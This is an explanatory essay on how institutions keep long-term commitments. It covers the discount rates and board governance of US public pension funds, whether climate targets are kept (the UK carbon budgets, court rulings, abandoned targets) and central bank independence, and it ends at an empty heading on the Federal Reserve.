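Most financial economists think the discount rate should reflect how certain the payment is. State constitutions and courts protect American public pensions strongly, which points to a rate close to the yield on safe bonds. The accounting standards for public funds instead allow the expected return on the fund's own assets. Since a revision in 2012, a fund that expects its assets to run out must use a municipal bond rate for the payments those assets will not cover. A fund that projects enough future contributions can still use its expected return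 for all payments.

This gives a board an unusual way to reduce its reported debt. Suppose that bonds should earn 4% a year and stocks 8%, and that a fund with 24 in assets owes 100 in 20 years:

| Share of assets in stocks | Expected return | Reported debt | Funded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 45.6 | 53% |
| 25% | 5% | 37.7 | 64% |
| 50% | 6% | 31.2 | 77% |
| 75% | 7% | 25.8 | 93% |

Buying stocks doesn't change the 24 or the 100, so the fund looks much healthier only because it has taken more risk.

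### American public funds and everyone else

In *Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates*, Andonov, Bauer and Cremers (2017) tested whether funds respond to this incentive, using data from 1990 to 2012 on more than 850 defined-benefit funds in the United States, Canada and Europe. Only the US public funds could justify a higher discount rate by taking more risk. US corporate funds and all Canadian funds had to base their rates on bond yields. Dutch funds, which made up most of the European sample, had to use 4% until 2004 and risk-free market rates after that.

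The comparison with American corporate funds helps to rule out causes that affect the whole country, and the comparison with foreign public funds helps to rule out causes common to public employers. Andonov and colleagues' draft of September 2016 gives these averages, in which "risky assets" include stocks, real estate, private equity, hedge funds and riskier bonds:

| Funds | Risky assets, 1993 | Risky assets, 2012 | Discount rate, 1993 | Discount rate, 2012 |
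|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 56.5% | 74.5% | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| US private | 66.5% | 61.7% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Canadian public | 53.1% | 65.1% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Canadian private | 58.5% | 59.2% | 7.7% | 5.4% |

The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from about 7% in 1994 to 1.8% in 2012, so a fund that held mostly bonds could no longer claim that it would earn 8%. For each percentage point that the yield fell, US public funds moved about three more percentage points of their money into risky assets, and their discount rates hardly changed. Canadian public funds, of which the sample had only five in 1993, also took more risk but still had to lower their discount rates.

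The share of members who are retired provides a sharper test. A fund with many retired members has to pay them soon and has little time to recover from a crash, so it would normally invest more cautiously. But it also owes more per member, so a lower discount rate adds more to its deficit and to the employer's bill. In the draft, a rise of 10 percentage points in the retired share at US public funds went with 5.9 points more in risky assets and a discount rate 0.75 points higher. At the other funds, the same rise went with 1.7 points less in risky assets and a discount rate 0.13 points lower.

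The 0.75 figure is relative to other funds' rates, so ageing public funds did not necessarily raise their own rates by that much. The method adjusts for changes that affected all funds in a given year, and most other funds were cutting their rates sharply. Compared with them, a US public fund that stayed near 8% had an increasingly high rate.

Besides taking more risk, US public funds earned about half a percentage point a year less, after costs, than the market benchmarks for the kinds of assets they held. No other group of funds fell short on average. A 10-point rise in the share of retired members was associated with returns a further 0.38 to 0.58 points lower. US public funds trailed American private funds by 2.4 points a year in private equity, real estate and other alternative investments, but there was no difference in cash and safe bonds. These figures measure how well funds chose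 investments within each type of asset, so they do not show that the funds would have earned more by holding bonds.

Andonov and colleagues acknowledge that US public funds may have had less skill. American companies had a separate reason to become cautious, because many had closed their pension plans to new employees and wanted to shed the risk. That reason weakens the comparison with corporate funds, but it does not explain why US public funds kept their discount rates so high while Canadian public funds lowered theirs.

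### Who sits on the board

At most US public funds, a board of trustees chooses both the investments and the discount rate. Andonov and colleagues examined 113 funds' boards, which had nine members on average. About 22% of trustees were state or local officials who held a seat because of their office or were appointed by another politician. Another 35% were mostly elected by the fund's members, who are current and retired public employees.

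Boards with more politicians or more elected members took more risk. According to the draft, a board made up entirely of politicians would hold about 10 percentage points more in risky assets than a board with none, and use a discount rate about half a percentage point higher. The law often fixed the make-up of these boards long ago. California's rules for county pension boards, for example, date from 1937, so today's deficits cannot have caused them.

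Politicians have a motive to understate what a pension fund owes, because doing so frees money for the current budget. In 1989 the New York State Common Retirement Fund, whose only trustee is the state comptroller, raised its assumed return from 8% to 8.75%. This cut contributions by $325 million a year and helped balance the state budget. If the investments fell short, later taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

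The evidence on elected members is more mixed. In Andonov and colleagues' draft, boards with more elected members took more risk but did not use higher discount rates. Anzia and Moe (2016), in *Interest Groups on the Inside*, did find higher rates among 109 state-run funds between 2001 and 2014. Boards on which employees had elected two-thirds of the trustees used discount rates 0.42 percentage points higher, on average, than boards with no elected employees. Governments whose funds had such employee-elected boards also paid about 7 percentage points less of the contribution that actuaries had calculated. Anzia and Moe call their analysis exploratory because the states differ in many other ways.

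They also think governors and treasurers are somewhat more responsible than elected employees, because voters may blame them for a pension crisis. *Political Embeddedness of Public Pension Governance* (Wang and Peng, 2018) supports this view. Among the 81 largest state-run plans, boards with closer ties to politicians were more likely to lower the discount rate than boards with more elected members. The three studies disagree about politicians, but none found that elected members made a board's discount rate more cautious.

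### A stake in the pension but not in the fund

Anzia and Moe disagree with earlier researchers, who expected elected trustees to guard a pension fund's money better than politicians would because the trustees have their own retirement at stake. In Anzia and Moe's view, members have a stake in their pensions but very little in the fund. If the fund runs short, the law still entitles them to what they have earned, and the employer has to find the money. When Orange County in California went bankrupt in 1994, its chief executive proposed cutting the budget by 40% and laying off 1,000 people, but the county met its pension obligations in full.

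Public employees can gain from underfunding. Low contributions leave the government with more money for wages and jobs, and they make generous pensions look cheap to voters. If risky investments do well, employees can more easily ask for higher pensions. Like the New England bank presidents whose wives kept their property, they could enjoy much of the gain while other people bore most of the loss.

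Pensions are not fully protected. In 2011 Rhode Island and New Jersey suspended the yearly increases that keep pensions in line with prices, and Rhode Island's law made the return of those increases depend on the fund's finances. But governments rarely take away pension rights that employees have already earned, so a deficit threatens younger workers more than those close to retirement.

Self-interest may not be the whole explanation either. Elected trustees are often teachers, police officers or firefighters who have never managed investments, and trustees who do not understand the discount rate cannot deliberately use it to understate what the fund owes.

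Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018), in *Political Representation and Governance*, tried to separate lack of knowledge from bad incentives. They looked at private equity and similar investments, where a good choice and a poor one can have very different results. They compared each kind of trustee with plan members who had been appointed to the board. The table shows how much lower the yearly return was when a group held 10 percentage points more of the seats:

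| Trustees | Lower yearly return, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| State officials appointed by other officials | 0.9 |
| State officials who sit by virtue of their office | 0.5 |
| Members elected by other members | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The elected members' results were worse partly because they had less financial experience, but state officials did worst despite relatively good financial training. *How Politicians Hurt Your Public Pension Plan* (Kiger, 2019), a summary from Stanford's business school, reports that boards with more officials put more money into local property and start-ups, which earned less. Returns were also lower where trustees had received more campaign money from the finance industry.

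The evidence is mixed on whether outside experts would help. Kiger reports that independent professionals tended to make the best investment decisions, but the published article found that trustees from the general public did no better than appointed plan members. In the earlier study of discount rates, boards with more trustees from the general public took more risk and used higher discount rates, although their returns were no worse.

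A board's overall design may matter more than any one group on it. The Center for Retirement Research's *Does Public Pension Board Composition Impact Returns?* scored 145 funds on their boards' structure, size, membership and length of service. Each extra point on this index went with investment returns about a quarter of a percentage point higher, according to Route Fifty's *It Matters Who Sits on Pension Boards and How Big They Are* (2019). This correlation does not show that changing a board would raise returns, because well-run states may have both better boards and better investment staff.

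### The case for using the expected return

Some arguments for discounting at the expected return are reasonable. A government that needs 100 in 20 years and expects to earn 7% can fairly ask why it should set aside more than 26. If it sets aside 46 and earns 7%, it will end up with about 177, and today's taxpayers will have paid for a surplus that later taxpayers enjoy. States also last longer than most companies and can wait for markets to recover.

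Suddenly lowering the discount rate would also strain government budgets. In 2012 the actuary of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, recommended cutting the rate from 7.75% to 7.25%. That would have raised the state's pension costs by as much as 4.2% of payroll. The board had rejected a similar proposal the year before because local governments were already short of money. This time it made half the recommended cut.

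The main reply is that the fund owes the pension whatever its investments earn. Suppose a fund owes 100 in 20 years and invests 26 now to cover it. Suppose its annual returns are independent, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and it has an even chance of averaging at least 7% a year. After 20 years, the fund has an even chance of holding less than 100 and about one chance in ten of holding 50 or less. Stocks have a higher expected return largely because investors want to be paid for bearing this risk. A board that counts the higher return in advance lets today's taxpayers benefit from it while later taxpayers bear the risk.

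Economists overwhelmingly accept part of this criticism. *How Accounting Rules Create Perverse Risk-Taking Incentives for US Public Pension Funds* cites a survey in which 98% of economists agreed that US public plans understate their liabilities. The Reason Foundation, which published the paper, is a think tank that campaigns for pension reform.

In *Toward an economic reformulation of public pension funding*, Costrell and McGee propose a compromise that would value the debt at a low-risk rate but take the expected return into account when setting contributions. Buying riskier assets would then no longer shrink the reported debt. This is a good answer because how much a government owes and how fast it should save are separate questions. A government may sensibly choose to rely on stock market gains, but it should first show how much it would owe without them.

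### What 85% funded means in 2026

The Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026), which covers 253 large state and local systems in the United States, projects a funded ratio of 85.0% and a shortfall of $1.13 trillion for the 2026 fiscal year. That ratio is up from 81.2% in 2025 and would be the highest since 2009, according to InvestmentNews' *Public pensions still $1.13T short despite best funded status since 2009* (2026). Employers now contribute a record 31.83% of payroll. InvestmentNews also warns that the funds have become heavily exposed to AI companies.

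The actuarial firm Milliman tracks the 100 largest public pension plans each month. Its *Public Pension Funding Index April 2026* (2026) reports that their funded ratio fell from 87.0% to 83.7% in March, after conflict in the Middle East hurt markets. Its *Public Pension Funding Index July 2026* (2026) reports that the ratio had recovered to 88.7% by the end of June. The median plan in that index assumes a return of 7.0% a year.

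Boards have lowered their assumed returns since 2017, when the median for state funds was 7.42%. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Pension Funds Reduce Assumed Rates of Return* (2019) estimated that cutting the discount rate by one point would add more than $500 billion, or 12%, to state funds' liabilities. If liabilities rose by the same percentage in Equable's figures, the funded ratio would fall from 85% to about 76%. If each further point had the same effect, discounting at 4% instead of 7% would lower it to about 60%.

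### Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden

Other countries have tried to stop today's officials from choosing a convenient estimate of what a pension fund owes, or to limit the harm when they do. During the period that Andonov and colleagues studied, Canadian employers had to close a pension deficit within five to ten years, while American public employers could take 30.

Canada also reformed its national pension, the Canada Pension Plan, when it seemed the plan might become unaffordable. In 1997 the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003. They gave the money to a new investment board that operates independently of ministers and must invest solely in the interests of contributors and pensioners. Ministers appoint its directors but cannot tell it what to buy. Major changes to the plan need the consent of two-thirds of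 the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population.

Every three years Canada's chief actuary checks whether contributions are high enough. If they are too low and the governments cannot agree on a remedy, the law raises contributions to cover half the gap, within limits, and stops pensions from rising with prices until the next review. This rule has never taken effect, but it means governments cannot put off dealing with a shortfall by doing nothing. An arm's-length board can still invest badly, and the returns of Canada's board were far below its benchmark in the year to March 2024.

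Dutch funds long promised pensions much as American ones do, but their boards had almost no say over the discount rate. A fund with assets below 105% of its liabilities had to submit a recovery plan, with higher contributions and less protection against inflation, so members could lose money if the fund did badly. Using the same discount rate for both countries, the economist Andrew Biggs calculated that American state and local plans had set aside only about half as much as Dutch plans for each unit of promised benefits (quoted in Schillerstrom, 2017, *Time to stop high-risk gamble*).

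Dutch funds measured their debts cautiously, so when interest rates fell after 2008, their reported debts rose faster than their investments. Dozens of funds cut pensions in 2013, and many did not raise pensions with inflation for a decade or more. Members struggled to see why their pensions should shrink while the funds were growing.

The Netherlands is replacing guaranteed pensions with a system in which each member has a share of the fund's assets. Under a law that took effect in July 2023, funds have until January 2028 to switch. Pensions will rise and fall with investment results, although reserves can soften the falls. A fund that has switched no longer has a guaranteed debt to understate, but its members carry risks that employers and later contributors used to share.

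Sweden's main state pension adjusts itself by formula. Each worker builds up a notional account that normally grows in line with average incomes, while the contributions mostly pay for current pensions. Every year the pension agency compares the system's assets, including an estimate of the value of future contributions, with what it owes:

balance ratio = (value of contributions + reserve funds) / pension debt

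If the ratio falls below 1, an automatic brake slows the growth of accounts and pensions. For example, if average incomes rose by 3% and the ratio was 0.98, accounts would grow under the original rule by 1.03 × 0.98 − 1, or about 0.9%, instead of 3%. Since 2017 the brake has applied only a third of the shortfall at a time, so they would grow by about 2.3%. Growth speeds up again when the finances recover.

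The brake means politicians don't have to vote for a cut, but they can still change the formula. After the financial crisis pushed the ratio below 1, parliament decided in 2009 to average the value of the reserve funds over three years, which made the first cut smaller. The government also lowered pensioners' taxes. These decisions were public, and the brake still worked. Pensions fell by 3.0% in 2010 and another 4.3% in 2011.

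## Which climate commitments are kept?

Sweden's pension brake takes effect automatically when money runs short, so it doesn't depend on anyone remembering an old promise or admitting to breaking it. Few climate commitments have a similar mechanism. A company or government announces a target for a distant year, and someone must later check whether it made the promised emissions cut.

### The targets that vanished

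Finnair, Finland's national airline, had an emissions target for 2020. When that year came, its financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, when it would emit no more than it removed or offset.

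Many other companies did much the same. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed up 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Companies report such targets mainly to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. The researchers classed a company as "disappeared" if they could find no result for its target in 2020 or later, and as "failed" or "achieved" if it reported one. They also searched news databases for coverage of the results.

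| Result | Companies | Share | News coverage of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% | 14 articles |
| Failed | 88 | 9% | 3 companies |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | None |

The true failure rate could range from about 8%, if every company that went silent had met its target, to 39%, if none had. Companies with good results have more reason to publish them, so the higher end seems more likely. The reported achievements also call for some caution, because companies reported their own results and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020.

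The 88 companies that failed to meet their climate commitments seldom publicized it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them, but only 26 reports acknowledged a shortfall, and only 16 of those used plain words such as "missing". None of the companies issued a press release about it. Only three of the failures reached the news, all at companies that had admitted them, so journalists seem to have relied on companies' own disclosures.

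Lu (2025) and the same co-authors report in their published abstract that when companies missed their targets, there was no significant market reaction and no significant change in media sentiment, environmental scores or shareholder proposals on the environment. Media sentiment and environmental scores had improved significantly when the same companies announced those targets.

When missing a target rarely brings bad publicity, companies have an incentive to promise too much. Suppose a company knows it will miss its target, and its chance of bad publicity is 3 in 88, or about 3.4%. On average, it still gains by announcing the target unless the harm from bad publicity is more than about 29 times the benefit of the announcement. If the company can drop the target without anyone noticing, even a large penalty won't deter it, because the penalty will never be applied.

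The lack of a market reaction does not prove that investors are indifferent. They could hardly react to failures they had not heard about, and a small effect might not show up in a sample of 88 companies. Lu and colleagues suggest fixed dates for publishing emissions results, like those for company earnings, so that a company's failure to report would at least be noticeable.

### A treaty without penalties

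Nearly every country has joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government chooses its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and every five years submits a new one that is supposed to be stronger than the last. Governments also report their progress every two years, and outside experts review the reports.

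The treaty requires countries to submit pledges and pursue policies aimed at meeting them, but it does not require them to meet the pledges. A committee can ask a government why it has not submitted a pledge or a report, but the treaty requires the committee to be "non-punitive".

An earlier treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, required a rich country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, so it announced in 2011 that it would leave the treaty, and it never made up the shortfall. When a country can avoid a penalty by leaving, the penalty mostly encourages it to leave. The Paris negotiators gave up enforcement so that more countries would join, although the United States has since left the Paris Agreement.

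The pledges remain far too weak. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares them each year with the cuts the treaty's goals would require. Its October 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives these figures:

| Change in global emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries meet their new pledges | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
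| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | −18% | −45% |

The last row describes the best outcome that UNEP still considers possible. Warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C, with about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Even on this path, later generations would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* puts that at about eight years of global emissions.

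*Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, as saying that "we've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions and now we're facing the consequences". Many of the officials who postponed cuts in the 1990s have since retired or died.

### The promises with the latest dates

Broken promises explain less of this gap than one might expect, because governments have mostly promised to do only a little more over the next decade than they are already doing. UNEP estimates that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that meeting the pledges for 2030 and 2035 would lower that only to 2.6°C.

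Their larger promises have later dates. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses governments' climate policies, makes its own estimates in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026):

| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.7°C |
| Also meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C |
| Also meet binding or formally submitted long-term targets | 2.1°C |
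| Also meet every other announced target | 1.9°C |

Governments have promised to avoid 0.8°C of warming, and 0.7°C of that depends on targets dated after 2035. This is partly because a net-zero target for 2050 affects emissions for the rest of the century. But most of the promised benefit still depends on people who have not yet taken office.

Some governments have tried to bind those successors by law. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* counted 137 national governments with net-zero targets, including the European Union and Taiwan, and found that 67% of the targets were in law or policy. That figure overstates how firmly governments are bound, because a policy document is much easier to drop than a statute. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts emissions instead of countries and estimates that legally binding legislation applies to 17.7% of the emissions covered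 by national net-zero pledges.

### Do climate policies and laws cut emissions?

The case for making climate commitments binding depends partly on whether climate policies work. EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) describes a UNEP review of more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. The review found that emissions from electricity averaged 9% below the level expected without the policies studied. Carbon taxes, emissions trading and other economic measures cut emissions by 5 to 13% across the sectors studied. UNEP warned that these results come from particular countries and periods and may not apply elsewhere.

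Of 69 large emissions cuts between 2000 and 2020, 63 came within two years of a new or stronger climate policy, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account of the same report, *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026).

That finding is weaker than it sounds. The numbers match those in a 2024 *Science* study by Stechemesser and colleagues, which covered about 1,500 policies in 41 countries and four sectors. On average, each sector in each country introduced or tightened a policy every two or three years, which means many of the large cuts would have followed a policy change by coincidence. Most of the policies also produced no large, sudden cut. The study is better evidence about which combinations of policies work than about whether a typical policy does.

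Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) tested climate laws more directly, using data on 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. They found that each new law reduced carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% a year during its first three years and by 1.79% a year after that. The effect came mainly from acts of parliament rather than government orders, and from countries with a strong rule of law. Countries that pass climate laws may be more willing to cut emissions anyway, and statistical controls cannot entirely remove that difference.

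### Britain's five-year budgets

The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act of 2008 was an early attempt to turn a distant climate goal into duties for the government of the day. It originally required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, compared with 1990, and Parliament raised this to net zero in 2019. The Act works in four steps:

1. About twelve years before each five-year period begins, ministers propose a limit on the country's total emissions for that period, called a carbon budget. The independent Climate Change Committee advises them on the level, and Parliament votes.
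2. The government must publish policies for meeting the budget.
3. The Committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must reply by mid-October.
4. If emissions exceed a budget, the government must explain how it will make up the excess later.

If setting a budget were the only step, ministers could easily set a demanding one and leave their successors to meet it. The annual report makes that harder because it assesses the plans of the ministers now in office, which is a form of process accountability.

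Britain has met every budget that has ended so far. The June 2026 progress report by the Climate Change Committee (2026) covers the later ones:

| Period | Year set | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 2009 | Met, with emissions 1% below the limit |
| 2013–2017 | 2009 | Met, 14% below |
| 2018–2022 | 2009 | Met, 15% below |
| 2023–2027 | 2011 | Well on track |
| 2028–2032 | 2016 | Credible policies in place |
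| 2033–2037 | 2021 | Plan meets it, but much of the plan is risky |
| 2038–2042 | 2026 | Newly set, at about 87% below 1990 |

The budgets up to 2032 date from before the net-zero goal, so meeting them exactly would leave the country behind schedule.

A better test is Britain's Paris pledge to cut emissions by at least 68% by 2030, which is stricter than the budget for that period but is not binding in British law. The Committee found credible plans for 44% of the cuts needed. Plans for another 15% carried some risk, plans for 19% carried significant risk, and plans for 4% were insufficient. The government's plan did not include the remaining 17%, although ministers said they were committed to the pledge.

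The same plan does meet the legally binding budget for 2033 to 2037 on paper, so legal force seems to somewhat influence what ministers plan for. But credible plans, or plans with only some risks, cover only about three-fifths of the cuts for that budget. The rest depend heavily on measures such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the plan gives little detail on how the country will build enough of them. Ministers who must produce a plan that meets the budget can do it by assuming that a future technology will deliver the missing cuts.

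Parliament passed the 2038–2042 carbon budget on 24 June 2026, as the Climate Change Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law* records. The Committee published its report on the shortfall for 2030 the same day.

### Recession, coal and the British record

British emissions are now half their 1990 level, but the Climate Change Act may not have caused much of the fall. Emissions were already falling in the 1990s, when power companies switched from coal to gas. The financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic then reduced them further.

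Economic weakness probably helped Britain meet its carbon budgets. Britain met the first so narrowly that it might well have missed it without the recession. The Climate Change Committee attributed much of the surplus in the second and third to slower growth, the pandemic and changes in how officials count emissions. It advised ministers against using that surplus to loosen later budgets.

Recession cannot explain the long decline in emissions, though, because the economy is about 80% larger than in 1990. If avoiding the financial crisis and the pandemic had made the economy 20% larger than it is now, with the same emissions per pound of output, emissions in 2025 would have been about 488 million tonnes instead of 407 million. That is still 40% below 1990.

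The end of coal explains much more. Electricity supply accounts for almost half of the fall in emissions since 2008, and Britain's last coal power station closed in September 2024. But the end of coal was partly a result of policy. Leroutier (2022) compared Britain, which introduced a carbon tax for power stations in 2013, with a weighted combination of other European countries that had followed a similar path before the tax. She estimated that the tax reduced the power sector's emissions by 20 to 26% a year on average between 2013 and 2017.

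The Treasury introduced that tax under separate legislation. The Act may have encouraged the tax by making ministers look for emissions cuts, but nobody can say how quickly Britain would have abandoned coal without the Act. The evidence on the Committee's influence is also indirect. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) found that politicians from different parties used its analysis in parliamentary debates, but this does not show how much the Committee reduced emissions.

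Much of Britain's recent progress in cutting emissions came from plants closing. Emissions fell by 1.8% in 2025, or about 7.5 million tonnes. According to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026), iron and steel emissions fell by 3.2 million tonnes, largely because the Port Talbot steelworks had shut its blast furnaces, and oil refining emissions fell by 0.9 million, mostly because two refineries closed. Together these falls equal more than half of the national fall. A government grant is helping to replace the blast furnaces with a cleaner electric furnace, but if Britain imports more steel in the meantime, some of the emissions will have moved abroad.

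Britain cannot repeat the emissions cuts it made by phasing out coal power. Electricity supply now produces only 7% of British emissions, about 28 million tonnes, while the 2030 pledge requires a further cut of 116 million tonnes. Most of that cut has to come from cars, heating and industry, where millions of households and businesses have to replace equipment. Road transport emissions rose by almost 3% in 2025, and the heat pumps installed that year saved only about 0.1 million tonnes.

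### What a court can order

A legally binding target gives people a chance to sue. British courts have used the Climate Change Act to examine how ministers made their plans. In 2022 the High Court ruled the government's net-zero strategy unlawful because the minister had approved it without enough information about what the policies would achieve. In 2024 the court rejected the replacement, partly because the minister had assumed that every policy would deliver in full. The government published another plan in October 2025.

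These rulings enforced one mark of a serious decision, which is stating how uncertain the plan is. They did not decide how many heat pumps Britain should install, and they did not directly cut emissions.

A group of mostly young people challenged a 2019 German law that required emissions to fall 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but gave too little detail about what would follow. In March 2021, the country's Constitutional Court objected to how much the law left until later, though it did not find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional.

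The court's reasoning relied on a carbon budget. The government's environmental advisers had estimated that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its share to keep warming to 1.75°C. The law allowed Germany to emit most of that by 2030. People would then have to make drastic cuts within a few years, which could restrict almost everything they do. The court held that the law already threatened their future freedom, so the claimants did not have to wait until the 2030s to sue.

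The case let people who would live with the result challenge the decision while its makers were still in office. In response to the court's 2021 ruling, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for net zero from 2050 to 2045 within a few months. The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but people not yet born could not have brought the case.

Courts have also ordered specific emissions cuts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands reduce its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government closed a coal power station early, and the country narrowly met the target, in large part because the pandemic reduced emissions.

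A court ruling is much weaker when politicians are willing to ignore it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in April 2024 that Switzerland had failed to protect its citizens adequately from climate change. Two months later, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

The Paris pledges may have gained some legal weight too. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that countries must make their pledges as ambitious as possible and make a proper effort to meet them. The opinion may help claimants in national courts, but it is not binding and carries no penalty.

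### Laws that parliaments can rewrite

In 2019 the Scottish Parliament set a legally binding target to cut emissions to 75% below 1990 levels by 2030. The Climate Change Committee had recommended 70%. Scotland then missed most of its annual targets, and in March 2024 the Committee concluded that the 2030 target was no longer credible. The Scottish government abandoned it the next month.

No court imposed a fine, and Parliament replaced the old targets with five-year budgets later that year. The law had not made an unrealistic target achievable, but it did prevent the target from disappearing quietly, as Finnair's had. A minister had to announce the failure and ask Parliament to change the law. The announcement also angered the Scottish Greens, who governed in coalition with the Scottish National Party. The coalition collapsed within days, and the first minister, Humza Yousaf, resigned. For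 politicians, that is a much larger personal loss than any company suffered in Lu and colleagues' study.

Germany also changed its law after exceeding emissions limits. The 2019 act set yearly limits for each sector, and a ministry whose sector exceeded its limit had to propose emergency measures within three months. The transport sector repeatedly exceeded its limits. In 2024 parliament replaced the requirement for each sector with a test based on projected emissions for the whole economy over several years. Supporters argued that it makes sense to cut emissions wherever that is cheapest. But the change meant the transport minister no longer had to propose emergency measures when transport alone exceeded its limit.

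New Zealand copied much of the British system in 2019, including the five-year budgets and an independent commission. In October 2025 its government announced a weaker target for methane, much of which comes from its large farming industry. Climate Action Tracker now lists New Zealand with the United States and Canada among the countries reversing their climate policies.

Britain could also drop its climate commitments. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of MPs opposed, but the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal it. She argued that its targets make energy more expensive and weaken the economy. Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero. Nigel Topping, who chairs the Climate Change Committee, warned in June 2026 that policy reversals damage investors' confidence, but the Committee can only advise.

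There is a reasonable democratic argument for letting voters reconsider a law that most of them had no part in choosing, although people living in 2100 will have had no say either. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, more than three years before the first budget designed for net zero (2033–2037) begins, so a new government could repeal the Act before then.

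## Do independent bodies and guardians of future generations survive political pressure?

British MPs can repeal the Climate Change Act with a simple majority. Some governments have tried to make their commitments harder to undo by giving a decision to an independent body, which has a defined task and members whom ministers cannot easily direct or dismiss. Central banks are the best-studied example. Several countries have also created offices to represent future generations, and two of the best-known offices lost their powers within six years.

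### Why a government might tie its own hands

Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning and well-informed government can have trouble keeping its word. Suppose a government announces that it will never build flood defences on a plain, because it wants nobody to live there. Builders know that if they put up houses anyway, the government will find it better to protect the houses than to let them flood. The plan is "time-inconsistent", meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out.

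Inflation has the same problem. Unions and employers agree on next year's wages according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. The public likes the extra jobs but dislikes inflation. A simple version of the model, which Barro and Gordon developed in 1983, combines the two in one measure of harm. With 8 as an arbitrary value for the benefit of surprise inflation, it is:

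harm = inflation² − 8 × (inflation − expected inflation)

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government delivers | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | −16 |
| 4% | 4% | 16 |
| 4% | 0% | 32 |

If people expect no inflation, the government does best by surprising them with 4%, which creates extra jobs. But people can work this out, so they expect 4%, and the government gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Zero inflation would then cause a recession. Everyone would be better off if the government could commit to zero in advance, but nobody believes the promise while the government remains free to break it.

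Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and then leaving that person alone. A banker who gives the cost of inflation four times as much weight as the public does would choose 1% inflation. People would expect 1%, and the harm to the public would fall from 16 to 1. Rogoff did not want a banker who cared only about inflation, because a jump in oil prices can raise prices and destroy jobs at the same time, and such a banker would make the unemployment much worse.

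In this account, independence works by removing a personal stake. Unlike a minister who faces an election in six months, a central banker with a long term of office does not gain from a short boom. Taleb and Sandis want deciders to have more to lose, but a personal stake can make a decision worse if the reward or penalty comes too early.

### Does independence lower inflation?

Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no clear link with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation seemed to do little harm to either.

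The correlation has other possible explanations. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent bank and stable prices. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that a bank's legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, but frequent replacement of its governor did. Even that link could partly arise because governments dismissed governors when inflation was already high.

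Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies of central bank independence and inflation. They saw signs that journals had favoured positive results, but still found an effect after allowing for this. Drechsel (2024) used records of meetings between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials, together with Richard Nixon's well-documented pressure on the Fed's chair before the 1972 election. He estimated that political pressure for lower interest rates caused a lasting rise in prices but did not increase output. In Turkey, President Erdoğan, who wanted low rates, removed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices rose everywhere that year, but few countries had inflation close to that level.

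Overall, the evidence makes it likely that central bank independence helps control inflation. It is weaker evidence that independent experts care about the distant future, because interest rates have most of their effect within two or three years. Caney, in *Political Institutions for the Future*, cites Christopher Adolph's research to argue that the far-sighted central banker is a myth. Adolph found that central bankers' views on inflation reflect their careers, and that those from private banks tend to want lower inflation than those from the civil service. Long terms protect central bankers from voters, but many still hope for another job afterwards.

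### The fight over the Federal Reserve

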